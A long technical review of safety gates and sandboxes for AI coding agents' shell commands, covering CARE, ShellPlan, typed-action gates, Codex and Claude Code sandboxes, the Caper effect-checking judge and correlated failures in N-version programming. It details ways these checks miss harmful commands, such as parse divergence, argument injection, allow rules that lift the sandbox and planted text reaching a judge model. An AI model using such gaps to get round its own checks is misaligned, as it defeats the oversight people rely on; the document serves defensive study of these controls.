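CARE did worse on dangerous commands from sources outside the main test. The researchers paired each new set with an equal number of safe commands and published F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with the share of refusals that are correct. For two of the sets, the scores and false-positive rates work out to these counts:

| Source of dangerous commands | Commands of each kind | CARE: caught | CARE: safe blocked | Regular expressions: caught | Regular expressions: safe blocked |
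|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTFOBins | 69 | 41 | 9 | 24 | 0 |
| Exploit-DB, an archive of published attacks | 123 | 66 | 10 | 86 | 2 |

The 22 regular expressions beat CARE on Exploit-DB in both respects. Published attacks often contain the same few destructive phrases, and a simple search finds them without weighing the context. CARE can dilute that evidence when its other layers contribute none. On a third set, 250 commands disguised in various ways, CARE caught about 90%, compared with 39% for the regular expressions. Canonicalisation probably explains much of that lead.

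CARE's false-positive rate was between 8% and 13% on the three sets, compared with 0.91% in the main test. The rate was higher partly because the researchers selected 170 of the 547 safe commands in the pool for looking dangerous but being harmless in context, such as one that deletes old temporary files. A developer whose agent often cleans up folders or changes permissions should expect a rate closer to these figures than to 0.91%.

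### Limits of judging one command at a time

CARE judges each command separately. The researchers exclude attacks that unfold over several steps, such as downloading a file, making it executable and later running it, or sending out data a little at a time. CARE still checks each step, but each may look harmless. Like dk-runner, CARE would miss a harmful test file.

The researchers also apply the main test's rates to a case where 1% of an agent's commands are dangerous. Out of 10,000 commands, CARE would stop about 76 dangerous ones, miss 24 and block about 90 safe ones. More than half of its refusals would be mistakes, even with a false-positive rate below 1%. If only one command in a thousand were dangerous, there would be about twelve mistaken refusals for every correct one, and users might start to dismiss all refusals.

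The researchers say that CARE only partly reduces risk, and they recommend also using a sandbox and later audits. Of the 53 dangerous commands that CARE missed in the main test, they labeled 30 as workspace escape, meaning that the command reaches outside the folder where the agent is supposed to work. The labels are approximate, but a sandbox that limits file access could stop many of these commands.

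## Running only what was checked in ShellPlan

Claude Code and CARE both parse a command before checking it. If the command passes, a shell receives the original text and parses it again. If the two parses differ, the shell may run a command that was never checked.

dk-runner avoids most parse divergence by refusing metacharacters. Claude Code asks a person about any command it cannot fully parse, but that doesn't help when it parses a command without trouble and gets a different result from the shell.

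A better parser would reduce disagreements, but a gate may parse only as much as it needs to decide. GitHub's *Bash Command Parser Specification* describes the parser behind the permission handler in its Copilot SDK, a toolkit for building agents, as a "lightweight recognizer" of command names. A small parser is easier to test, but Bash still interprets the approved text by its own, much longer set of rules.

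*ParseGap* (Li, 2026) reports that the command checks of all eight coding agents tested could approve commands with prohibited effects, and traces the failures to 17 root causes. It also presents ShellPlan, a gate designed to avoid interpreting the command text a second time after the check. ShellPlan parses the text once, checks the result and starts the programs itself.

### One reading of a restricted language

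ShellPlan accepts only part of the Bash language. It compiles the command text into a plan, a data structure that records whether each piece of the text is a program name, an argument, a redirection or something else. A semicolon inside quotation marks becomes part of an argument, so no later step can treat it as the end of a command.

A plan consists of simple commands that run in sequence, conditionally or in a pipeline. The name of each program must appear literally in the text, because a gate cannot approve a name that a variable will supply later. Arguments may contain variables, file-name patterns and command substitutions. ShellPlan compiles the contents of a substitution into a smaller plan and checks it the same way. The language has no loops or functions. ShellPlan escalates any text it cannot compile, meaning it refers the request to a person, or refuses it if there is nobody to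 ask.

Suppose a model wants to know which libraries a project uses most. It requests a pipeline that finds the import lines in the Python files of the current folder, sorts them and counts the repeats:

`grep -h '^import' *.py | sort | uniq -c`

ShellPlan would compile this line into three commands joined by pipes:

| Program | Arguments already known | Arguments to expand later |
|---|---|---|
| `grep` | `-h`, `^import` | `*.py` |
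| `sort` | None | None |
| `uniq` | `-c` | None |

ShellPlan would then check the plan before starting anything. A typical read-only policy permits all three programs. Each program has a specification that lists its permitted options and limits its other arguments, and ShellPlan compares `-h`, `-c` and the rest with these lists. The line has no redirections and sets no variables, so there is nothing else to approve at this stage.

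Before starting `grep`, ShellPlan replaces `*.py` with the matching file names, such as `app.py` and `rain.py`, and rechecks the arguments against the specification. The second check guards against argument injection by a file name that begins with a hyphen. ShellPlan also confirms that each program file lies outside the workspace, the folder where the agent works. Otherwise an attacker could put a program called `sort` in the workspace and wait for the agent to run it. ShellPlan then sets up the pipes and starts the three programs directly, each with an argument array.

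If the model added `> counts.txt`, a read-only policy would stop the whole line, because it allows output only to `/dev/null`, which discards everything. Under a policy that permits writing in the workspace, ShellPlan would check the path before approval and again while opening the file. It opens each folder on the path in turn, without following symbolic links. Before emptying the file, it checks that the file is an ordinary one with no second name elsewhere. The file-search tool couldn't check a folder while opening it, because it left the opening to `grep`.

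### Why ShellPlan also specifies options

An earlier prototype of ShellPlan had no specifications for individual programs. Li tested it on 55 commands that used only permitted programs but gave them arguments that would make them write files or start other programs. The prototype admitted 32 of them.

These failures occurred because a gate can parse a command correctly, identifying the exact program and arguments, without determining what the arguments will make the program do. dk-runner refuses options on a denylist, whereas ShellPlan's specifications list the allowed options, so ShellPlan escalates unfamiliar ones. With these specifications in place, ShellPlan admitted none of the 55.

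OpenAI used a similar format in *execpolicy legacy*, an older set of rules for its coding agent, Codex. The rule for the copying program `cp` permits three spellings of the option that copies folders with their contents. It also requires one or more files to read, followed by exactly one file to write. The order matters because the position of a file name determines whether `cp` reads or overwrites the file, and a list of options alone would not record that. The rule also includes two tests, one set of arguments that it must accept and one that it must reject.

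ShellPlan has specifications for 20 programs, including `grep`, `sort` and `find`. Two of them need extra care because their behaviour depends on more than their options. One is the text editor `sed`, which takes a small script as an argument that can write files or run commands. GNU's version has a `--sandbox` option that disables these features, and ShellPlan adds it to every `sed` command. It can do this safely because it starts the program itself and does not have to edit a line of shell text.

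Git also follows the repository's settings, some of which name other programs to run. Before each Git command, ShellPlan reads those settings and continues only if every one is on an allowlist. Only six read-only operations, such as `git status` and `git log`, have specifications.

A specification can disagree with the program. If it records an option as taking no value, but the program reads the next word as that option's value, the gate and the program will interpret the rest of the arguments differently. This resembles parse divergence, though no shell is involved. Li checked the specifications against the installed programs for such mismatches and found nine in an early version and none across 1,213 options in the final version. That result is reassuring about how the programs read their arguments, but it doesn't establish what every option does.

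Twenty programs is a small number for a coding agent, and each new specification takes work. Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues (2025) tried to automate that work in *Caruca*. Their system uses a language model to extract a command's options from its manual. It then runs the command with many combinations of options and files, and records what each run reads, writes and deletes. It produced correct specifications for 59 of 60 commands.

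Lamprou and colleagues built Caruca for tools that speed up scripts or find bugs in them, where a rare omission does little harm. By default it tries at most four options at once, which covers 99.998% of the commands in a large collection of scripts from GitHub, but an attacker could use five. Caruca also does not test how environment variables change a command's behaviour. Its output would make a useful first draft for a security specification if the gate refused every combination Caruca had not tried.

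### What the two theorems guarantee

Li gives two theorems about ShellPlan. Under the first, called single interpretation, if ShellPlan cannot compile a request or the plan fails a check, no requested command starts and no file named in a redirection is opened. The only programs that run are a few fixed, read-only probes, such as those that inspect Git's settings. If the plan passes, every process that ShellPlan starts directly is either a checked command from the plan or one of these probes, and no part of the request's text goes to a shell.

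ShellPlan does not need to interpret a command exactly as Bash would, because it runs the interpretation it checked. A difference from Bash therefore produces a wrong result rather than letting an unchecked command run, whereas with an ordinary gate any difference is a possible way around the checks. Li found one such error in ShellPlan, in which a substituted command inside a pipeline received no input where Bash would have supplied some. The error could mislead a model, but it started no unapproved program.

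The first theorem covers only the processes that ShellPlan starts directly. An approved program could start more processes, which the second theorem, effect containment, addresses. When every program in the plan has a specification, this theorem limits the running processes to the approved commands, the probes and any helpers that trusted configuration specifies for them. Apart from anything those helpers write, the only files written are approved redirection targets, temporary files made by `sort`, and an index that Git refreshes when it reports on a repository.

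The second theorem assumes that the attacker controls only the text the agent reads and the files in the workspace. The programs installed elsewhere on the computer, the configuration outside the workspace and the environment variables that ShellPlan inherits must be trustworthy. The theorem also assumes that each program behaves as its specification describes. If `grep` had an undocumented way to write a file, the theorem would not hold, even if ShellPlan parsed the command correctly.

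The theorem also covers only writes, so if a policy permits `cat`, effect containment does not prevent `cat` from printing a private key stored outside the project. The proofs concern a formal model of ShellPlan, so they apply to the code only to the extent that it matches the model.

### Approving one exact action

The gate described in Jing's *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (2026) checks a typed action, which records the operation, its arguments and the real locations of the files involved. A model can send a typed action directly, which leaves no shell text to interpret. If it sends a command line instead, a separate component first converts it into a typed action.

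The converter marks pipelines, command substitutions and some other constructs as undecidable, and the gate does not approve them automatically. The gate would therefore hold back the harmless `grep` pipeline that ShellPlan can compile. An approved action receives a single-use credential for only that operation, those arguments and those particular files. If anything changes between approval and execution, the credential is no longer valid.

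Two faults show that typed actions don't remove every disagreement. In the first, the converter failed to parse some broken commands but reported success with an empty list of arguments. The gate had no targets to check, so it allowed the commands. Jing fixed this by making the converter report an error when parsing fails, so that the gate fails closed. In the second, the converter and the direct channel gave one field different roles, and the gate reached opposite decisions on the same request.

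Of 65 test scripts, 25 produced prohibited effects without Jing's gate and none did with it, while all eight harmless scripts still ran. But Bash ran the scripts that the gate approved, so it still read them a second time after the gate had. ShellPlan's main advantage over this setup is that it executes the checked plan directly.

### How strong the attack results are

Li ran ShellPlan on six collections of attacks under read-only policies, and it admitted none of the 4,174 active cases. A gate that refused everything would do the same, so the results on harmless commands matter just as much. In a separate set, ShellPlan escalated 12 of 161 read-only commands (7.45%) and admitted none of 316 commands that did more than read. The two existing checkers that came closest each admitted two of the 316 and escalated 28 and 37 of the read-only commands.

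The paper is a preprint by a single author, who designed ShellPlan, chose the tests and ran them. The 4,174 cases are not a random sample of what attackers might try, so the lack of successful attacks does not put a reliable upper limit on ShellPlan's failure rate.

Li's own audits give a better idea of how hard the design is to implement. A first round of close reading and automated testing found 15 faults, eight of which affected security. After repairs, a second round found 18 more, including six that affected security. In the third round, none of 21 active attacks succeeded, although Li found that the check on file writes missed one unusual arrangement of Git's internal files. The results are clearly improving, but another auditor might well find faults that Li missed.

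Nobody appears to have replicated the results independently, and doing so would be hard for now because the code, full proofs and test data are not yet public. Li plans to release them after publication and a 90-day disclosure period, which began in late November 2026 to give developers time to fix the affected agents.

### Ten models at work behind the gate

To test what happens when a model can respond to a refusal, which a fixed list of attack commands can't show, Li gave ten models 19 tasks each: nine attacks, six ordinary development tasks, and four harmless tasks whose instructions asked for shell features that ShellPlan does not support. Each model did every task without a gate and with each of three gates, for a total of 760 runs. The gates permitted the same 15 programs for inspecting files. Nobody was available to approve escalated commands, so the gates refused them, but the model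 could try again or use a separate tool for reading files.

| Gate | Attacks that succeeded (of 90) | Harmless tasks completed (of 100) | Median gate time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 93 | 0 ms |
| Checker from Roo Code, a coding agent | 56 | 84 | 2.11 ms |
| Model judge | 6 | 87 | 6,062 ms |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1.28 ms |

The times are totals for tasks with at least one shell command. The judge was a model on a remote server, so part of its six seconds may come from the connection. A local judge like CARE's would probably be much faster. ShellPlan's delay is too short for a user to notice.

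ShellPlan's security advantage over the model judge is less certain than it looks in the table. Li's 95% confidence interval for the attack rate is 0 to 4.1% with ShellPlan and 3.1 to 13.8% with the judge. These intervals assume that the 90 runs are independent, but the runs are nine attacks, each repeated with ten models, and a tenth attack of a different kind could change the comparison. A second benchmark with 25 attack tasks gives ShellPlan some support, since attacks succeeded in none of the 250 runs with ShellPlan, compared with 146 of 250 without a gate.

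ShellPlan's protection reduced the number of harmless tasks completed by 19. Fifteen of those tasks called for unsupported features, which Li included to see how well models would recover. On the ordinary development tasks, the number completed fell from 53 to 49 out of 60, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.125).

With ShellPlan, the six most capable models completed all 36 of their ordinary tasks, the same number as without a gate. They also completed 20 of the 24 tasks with unsupported features, usually by finding another command that did the same job. The four smaller models completed 33 of their 40 harmless tasks without a gate but only 18 with ShellPlan. A strict gate therefore makes much more sense for a developer who uses a strong model than for one who uses a small model to save money.

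### Everyday work that ShellPlan cannot do

The commands used in benchmark tasks may not resemble those that agents ordinarily use. Li also counted how many read-only commands ShellPlan would have admitted in records of agents repairing real software projects. It would have admitted 343 of 456 (75.2%) in a set from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and none of 108 in a set produced with the agent platform OpenHands.

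The OpenHands agent started every command with `cd` and the project's folder. ShellPlan does not support `cd`, which would require tracking the current folder. Across both sets, 198 of the 221 refusals were due to `cd` or `nl`, a line-numbering program that has no specification.

Li suggests extending ShellPlan to support both. An agent's developers could also work around the first problem by giving the tool a separate field for the folder, as dkod's developers did in dk-runner. Other gaps would take longer to close. ShellPlan admitted only 434 (28.5%) of the 1,523 commands Li tested from NL2Bash, the collection that supplied CARE's safe commands. A read-only policy should refuse some of the others because they do more than read files, but a general-purpose assistant would probably still meet frequent refusals.

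ShellPlan is also much better suited to inspecting a project than to changing it. Even with permission to write in the workspace, it allowed only two of 20 ordinary changes under one policy and four under another. It blocked all eight attempts to alter Git's internal files. A coding agent would need a separate tool for editing, with its own checks.

ShellPlan's strongest guarantee, effect containment, does not apply to test runs. A policy may permit `pytest`, but the program has no specification and executes whatever code the project contains. When Li added `pytest` to a read-only policy and replayed the SWE-bench records, 44 of 398 admitted commands had effects that the policy did not allow, and all 44 were test runs. ShellPlan had interpreted each of these commands correctly and started exactly the program it had approved.

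## The operating-system sandbox beneath the rules in OpenAI Codex

Text checks and compiled plans cannot show what a test run will do, but the operating system can still limit what the run is able to do. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies heavily on these limits. It runs routine commands in a sandbox without asking, and asks for approval mainly when a command needs to do something the sandbox forbids.

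### Limits on the process

A program can write to a disk or contact another computer only by making a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. By then the shell has interpreted the command text, and the request concerns one particular file or address. A sandbox applies its limits at this point, so the wording of the command no longer matters. `cp`, a Python script and a compiled test program all make the same kind of system call to open a file for writing, and the kernel applies the same limits to each.

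On Linux, Codex starts commands through bubblewrap, a program that gives a process its own view of the file system, in which some folders can be read-only and others missing. Codex also uses seccomp, a kernel feature that blocks chosen system calls. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex can fall back on Landlock where a system does not fully support this arrangement. Landlock attaches access rules to the process, such as permission to write only below a certain folder, without changing its view of the file system. A process can add stricter rules later but cannot remove existing ones. On macOS, Codex uses the built-in Seatbelt framework, with a profile for each sandbox mode.

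Child processes inherit these limits. OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists Git, package managers and test runners as examples. The limits therefore also apply to the harmful test file that dk-runner's validator missed. If the sandbox permits writing only in the project, `pytest` starts normally, but the test's attempt to delete a folder in the user's home directory fails, even though no check has read the file.

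The simplest network limit is to give the process no connection. To permit some destinations, the host can run a proxy, a program that relays traffic, and make it the process's only route to the network. The proxy compares each destination with a list of domains. Anthropic notes in its sandbox documentation that file and network limits depend on each other. Without network limits, a command could send out a private key it could read, and it could alter the system to gain network access if there were no file limits.

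### Codex's modes and approval settings

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox mode determines what commands can do, and a separate approval policy determines when Codex has to ask for approval.

| Sandbox mode | Files | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Codex can inspect files; it needs approval to edit them or run commands | Needs approval |
| Workspace-write | Commands can also write in the current folder and in temporary folders | Off unless the user turns it on |
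| Full access | No limits | No limits |

Workspace-write mode keeps a few folders inside the project read-only. These include `.git`, which holds the repository's history and hooks, and `.codex`, which holds Codex's settings for the project, so a sandboxed command cannot loosen those settings. dk-runner takes a similar precaution by reading the pipeline file from the main copy of the repository.

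Codex recommends workspace-write mode for folders under version control and read-only mode for others. The usual approval policy, "on-request", lets Codex work inside the sandbox and ask when it needs to go outside it. Under "untrusted", it automatically runs only read operations known to be safe and asks about other commands. Under "never", it does not ask.

The sandbox still applies when the "never" policy turns off approval prompts. In an automated job with that policy and the read-only sandbox, Codex can only read files. Only full access removes the sandbox's limits, and OpenAI advises against combining it with "never".

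A user can also send approval requests to a second model, which OpenAI calls Auto-review. It checks for attempts to send out data, find credentials, weaken security or destroy files. Codex blocks the action if the review times out or returns an answer that Codex cannot read. Auto-review covers only requests that already need approval, so it does not check commands that stay inside the sandbox. OpenAI presents this as an advantage because fewer prompts mean less approval fatigue.

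### A mistaken copy outside the project

Suppose an agent is working in `/home/ana/weather app`, and Ana asks it to reset the project's settings from a sample file. The model believes that the session is in the subfolder `src`, so it requests:

`cp sample.json ../settings.json`

The session is actually in the project's top folder, so the two dots refer to Ana's home folder, where another program keeps its own `settings.json`. The gate approves the command because `cp` is on its allowlist. The host runs approved commands in a workspace-write sandbox.

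1. The shell starts `cp` with the two file names as arguments.
2. `cp` opens `sample.json` for reading, which the sandbox permits.
3. `cp` asks the kernel to open `/home/ana/settings.json` for writing. The file is outside the workspace, so the kernel returns an error and the file keeps its contents.
4. `cp` prints the error and stops. The host passes the message to the model, which can check the current folder and try again.

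The allowlist approved a harmful command, but the sandbox contained the mistake without a list of the ways `cp` can go wrong. A careful path check could also have caught the command, but only by tracking the session's current folder correctly.

### Damage inside the workspace

Now suppose the session is in `src`, and Ana has spent an hour editing the project's `settings.json` and wants the agent to reset a different file. The same command overwrites her work, and the sandbox permits it because the agent must be able to edit the project. File limits strict enough to prevent this mistake would also stop the agent from doing its job.

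Because the `.git` folder is read-only, Ana can restore any version she has committed, but she loses her last hour of changes and any file that Git does not track. This is one reason OpenAI advises users to commit often.

Li tested workspace-write mode in November 2026 on 28 commands that alter files in a project. The sandbox protected all eight targets inside `.git` and allowed all 20 changes to ordinary files, as OpenAI intends. Codex's built-in check for dangerous commands classified 27 of the 28 as safe to run without asking. Auto-review would not have examined the ordinary changes either. Wu and colleagues left auto-review out of their comparison of approval systems because most of the harmful actions in their tests would never have been sent to it.

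A permitted write can also cause harm later. Codex can edit build scripts and package hooks because they are project files, and a developer may later run them in a terminal with no sandbox. OpenAI's documentation for its newer permission profiles, which are still in beta, warns about this. The profiles let a user make chosen project folders read-only and hide files that hold passwords. These restrictions reduce the damage a mistake can do, but each one also rules out some legitimate work.

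### How Claude Code's sandbox differs

Claude Code also uses bubblewrap and Seatbelt, but users have to turn the sandbox on. By default, sandboxed commands can then write only in the working folder. They can still read most of the computer, including the usual locations of private keys, unless the user denies access. Claude Code prompts the user the first time a command needs a domain, since none are allowed in advance. Its proxy does not inspect encrypted traffic, so data could leak through a large site such as GitHub if the user permits it.

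In Claude Code, an allow rule removes the prompt but does not by itself remove the sandbox. If a command fails because of the sandbox, the model may request a retry outside it. Claude Code applies the ordinary permission rules to that request and asks the user unless they already allow the command, so an existing allow rule could apparently approve the retry too. Users can disable these retries.

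The two products also differ in what they do when the sandbox doesn't work. If Claude Code's sandbox cannot start, for example because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it, unless an administrator has set it to refuse to start. Codex's permission profiles fail closed, meaning that Codex refuses to run a command if the operating system cannot enforce the chosen profile. Refusing is a much safer default, since people easily miss a warning at startup and may then rely on protection they don't have.

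### Rules as exemptions

Codex also has command rules, which OpenAI still describes as experimental. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, each rule compares the opening words of a command with a pattern and leads to one of three decisions: allow, prompt or forbid. If several rules match, Codex applies the strictest. It splits a line of joined commands only when the line consists of plain words and simple operators. If the line contains a redirection, a variable or a file-name pattern, Codex treats the whole line as a single call to the shell, so a rule for one of the programs inside it will not match. This avoids many parse divergences but leads to more prompts.

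Codex differs from Claude Code mainly in the meaning of "allow", which OpenAI defines as "Run the command outside the sandbox without prompting." An allow rule in Codex therefore exempts a command from the sandbox as well as from the prompt.

A command that looks up a proposed change on GitHub, for example, needs network access, which the sandbox normally blocks. In *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, OpenAI (2026) explains that its engineers can run common harmless commands of this kind outside the sandbox without approval. OpenAI argues in its sandbox guide that an exception for a few commands is often better than wider access for all of them. This is reasonable as long as the exempted commands do only what the rule's author expects.

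### Tests of the read-only sandbox

Li also ran three collections of unwanted commands in Codex's read-only sandbox, separately from the command rules. After each command, monitoring software compared the files in the workspace and in certain folders outside it with their earlier state.

| Collection | Cases | Lasting file changes |
|---|---|---|
| Examples from published security advisories | 33 | 0 |
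| Permitted programs with harmful arguments | 55 | 0 |
| Changes to project files | 28 | 0 |

The sandbox prevented every lasting change that the monitors could detect. The 116 cases all depend on the same few kernel mechanisms, so they are weaker evidence than 116 independent tests would be. They also don't measure whether a command could read secrets. But the second row shows why the sandbox belongs beneath a text check. Its 55 commands are the same set that exposed the weakness of ShellPlan's prototype, and Codex's rule checker approved 39 of them when its rules allowed common inspection programs. The sandbox could stop the writes without analysing the arguments.

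In version 0.171.0, which Li tested, a matching allow rule also removed the sandbox, so one decision controlled both layers. This agrees with OpenAI's definition of "allow", but users who choose read-only mode would probably expect it to apply to every command. Li considers this a defect and reported it to OpenAI on 22 November 2026. Later versions may behave differently.

### Why approval must never loosen confinement

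For an unwanted write to succeed when the gate and the sandbox are separate, both have to let it through. The probability is:

`P(gate wrongly approves) × P(sandbox permits the write, given a wrong approval)`

In Li's three collections, the second factor was zero whenever the sandbox was running. If approval removes the sandbox, that factor becomes one and the whole system is exactly as reliable as the gate, because the sandbox is missing when the gate wrongly approves a command. The sandbox still restricts commands that no rule has approved, but without it, those commands would have led to a prompt or a refusal.

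Approval must therefore never loosen confinement. Li follows this rule in ShellPlan, which never changes its host computer's sandbox settings. However, Li's trial of ShellPlan inside Codex did not combine the two protections either, because ShellPlan's commands ran under an account with few privileges but outside Codex's sandbox.

Some approved commands need more access than the sandbox gives. The rule allows them to have it but requires a separate decision, so that permission to run a command does not also determine which files and addresses it can reach. For example, a command that looks up a change on GitHub needs access to one domain but not to the home folder. Anthropic takes the same approach to file access, advising users to grant access to the one folder a tool needs instead of taking the tool out of the sandbox.

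The sandbox's limits should not come from the model's request either. OSV's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025) records a fault in early versions of Codex that could make a folder chosen by the model writable, even one outside the folder where the user started the session.

### How Caper judges changes inside the workspace

A sandbox cannot protect Ana's hour of work, because the agent has permission to edit the file that contains it. Protecting it requires comparing the change with what she asked for. Caper, a system by Wu and colleagues, tries out each command and makes this comparison before keeping the command's effects.

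Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's container before each command. It then runs the command under `strace`, a program that records the system calls of a process and all its children. Caper holds back the output so that the agent learns nothing from the command until there is a decision.

The raw record is far too long to be useful, mostly because it is full of routine system calls, such as those that load standard libraries. Caper removes the routine activity it recorded when the container started and keeps lasting file changes, attempts to connect to the network, output, and reads of protected files such as password files. It finds the file changes by comparing the workspace before and after the run, and for small text files it includes the changed lines. It also lists which files a process had read before it wrote output or tried to connect, since the process might be sending out their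 contents. The median report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the raw record.

A model then receives the report, the command, the user's task and the conversation so far. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changed container and gives the agent the output, so the command runs only once. If it refuses, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason. Caper follows the design rule because an approval never moves the command outside the container.

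One of the paper's examples resembles Ana's problem. A user asks the agent to deploy a project with a compiled tool. The tool also replaces a source file with a one-line comment. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the command. Caper's report included the lost code, and the model rejected the command. The agent then copied the files into place without the tool.

### Results on two benchmarks

The researchers tested Caper on 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark of reasonable requests that cause harm if an agent carries them out carelessly. They compared it with six other systems, including CARE and YoloFS, which lets each command run, shows the agent what changed and relies on the agent to undo any damage.

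| System | Harm occurred | Completed safely | Refused or paused safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 57.4% | 9.1% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 54.1% | 14.1% |
| CARE | 15.0% | 47.9% | 13.6% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 18.3% |
| Claude Code with Caper instead of its classifier | 10.0% | 45.5% | 20.7% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 48.6% | 19.1% |

Caper had the lowest rate of harm, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.0% to 9.1%. The researchers emphasise that it kept the share of safe outcomes as high as it was without approval, but they count refusals as safe. The share of tasks completed safely fell by about nine percentage points. CARE completed about as many tasks safely but allowed more than twice as much harm, so Caper is clearly better on this benchmark.

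The researchers corrected SABER's scoring after finding false alarms in their own runs, and this correction could have favoured their system, Caper. But under the original scoring, Caper's harm rate was still lower than that of the best existing system (9.0% versus 16.0%), so the ranking does not depend on the correction.

YoloFS did no better than having no approval at all. One reason is that an agent cannot take back a password it has already sent. On the second benchmark, which hides the harm in a project's own tools, agents using YoloFS undid nothing in 36 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and 33 of those ended in harm. Caper has a separate model decide before the changes become permanent, which seems to matter a great deal.

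The second benchmark also pairs each dangerous task with a harmless one that has the same request and command. The researchers used the pairs to test how much the report of effects contributed.

| What the model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with effects predicted by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
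| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predictions reduced harm at least as well as observations, but the model still blocked most of the harmless twins because it could not be sure what a tool would do. Observing the command run mainly helped the model approve harmless work with confidence. A weaker model also blocked far fewer harmless twins when it had the report, but its rate of harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%, so the evidence helps only if the model can judge it.

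### What Caper costs and where it stops

Caper is slow compared with a text check. The median decision took 3.2 seconds, and the container added about half a second for an approved command and a second and a half for a refused one. A typical SABER task involves around ten decisions, so the agent would wait more than half a minute. The cost of model calls rose from about 0.6 to 1.9 US cents per task. Few users would mind this overhead for a command that builds or deploys a project, but it is a lot for one that lists a folder. A developer could reasonably let simple read-only commands skip the procedure.

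Restoring a snapshot undoes changes only inside the container. Caper therefore needs the network to be off or tightly limited, and it can't safely try out a command meant to change a remote server. It also observes only one run, so a script may look harmless and then behave differently later or in another environment.

Caper's model reads earlier command output and a report whose contents partly depend on the command, so planted text could reach it. Claude Code's classifier avoids that risk by leaving out command results, but it then has no evidence of what a tool did. Caper's instructions tell the model to treat the material as evidence and not to follow any instructions in it. The researchers have not yet tested this precaution against an attacker who knows about Caper and adapts to it, and neither benchmark includes one.

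## Whether separate checks fail on the same commands

In Codex, an allow rule could remove both the approval prompt and the sandbox, so one wrong decision defeated both. Checks usually depend on each other in less obvious ways. They may use the same parser, lack the same information, or fail on the same difficult commands. The more often two checks fail on the same commands, the less protection the second one adds.

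### The product rule

Take a gate with three checks, each of which misses 10% of harmful commands. A command runs only if all three pass it. If the checks fail independently, the share of harmful commands that gets past all of them is

`0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.001`

or 0.1%. Independence has an exact meaning here: knowing that one check missed a command doesn't change the chance that another will miss it. Without that condition, nobody can simply multiply the three rates.

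Now let all three checks rely on one parser, which misreads 2% of harmful commands so badly that every check misses them. On the other 98%, each check still misses 10%, independently of the others. The joint miss rate becomes

`0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.02098`

or about 2.1%, which is 21 times the product rule's answer. Almost all the misses now come from the parser. A developer who tested the checks one at a time would hardly notice, because the miss rate of each rises only from 10% to 11.8%.

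A fourth check on the same parser's output would reduce the joint rate from 2.10% to 2.01%, and adding more such checks could never bring it below 2%. A sandbox doesn't use the parser. If it stopped 90% of harmful commands, including 90% of those the parser misread, the joint rate would fall to 0.21%.

A shared parser is fairly easy to spot, but it is much harder to tell whether checks with no code in common fail independently. Software engineers argued about a very similar question in the 1980s.

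### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The argument concerned N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately. A computer runs all the versions and uses the answer most of them give. If the versions fail independently, a majority will rarely be wrong at the same time, even if no single version is especially reliable. Engineers had already used pairs of separately written programs in the Airbus A310's wing controls and in Swedish railway signalling.

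Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students wrote 27 programs from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to read simulated radar reflections, work out which of fifteen conditions they met, and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Before entering the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program.

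Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on the same million random inputs. They compared the results with those of another program, which had already been through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time.

But the programs tended to fail on the same inputs. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. The actual number was 1,255, roughly ten times as many, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, and the excess, about 100 standard deviations, was far larger than that required.

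Programs written at different universities failed on the same inputs, so bad habits that programmers might have learned at the same university do not explain the result. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them. If these two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the programmers' knowledge of mathematics. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. Separate teams made this mistake because it was easy to make, not because of a fault in the specification.

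Voting among three versions still made the system much more reliable. Across the possible groups of three, a majority failed on an average of 0.004% of inputs, compared with 0.07% for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the product rule would have given about 0.0001%. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, add that some groups of three did considerably worse than some of the single programs, so the average is a poor guide to how any one group will perform.

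### The critics and the 1990 reply

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students. Knight and Leveson (1990) quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics said that the programs came from a casual classroom exercise, that 200 tests were too few, and that a six-page specification left little room for different designs. They believed a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults.

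They also ran their own experiment, in which teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair of these was identical. Later testing and inspection found eleven more faults, including one identical pair.

Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults does not test whether programs fail independently, because two different faults can cause failures on the same input. In their own programs, some of the faults that caused joint failures looked unrelated and were in quite different parts of the code. The UCLA group had not published the failure rates needed for a proper test. Its 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the teams less freedom to differ. The programs in the earlier UCLA experiments that did report failure rates were much less reliable than Knight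 and Leveson's.

Their best evidence came from a later NASA project, in which four universities wrote 20 programs by a method close to the one UCLA preferred. Those programs did not fail independently either. John Kelly, one of the critics, was in the group that reached this conclusion.

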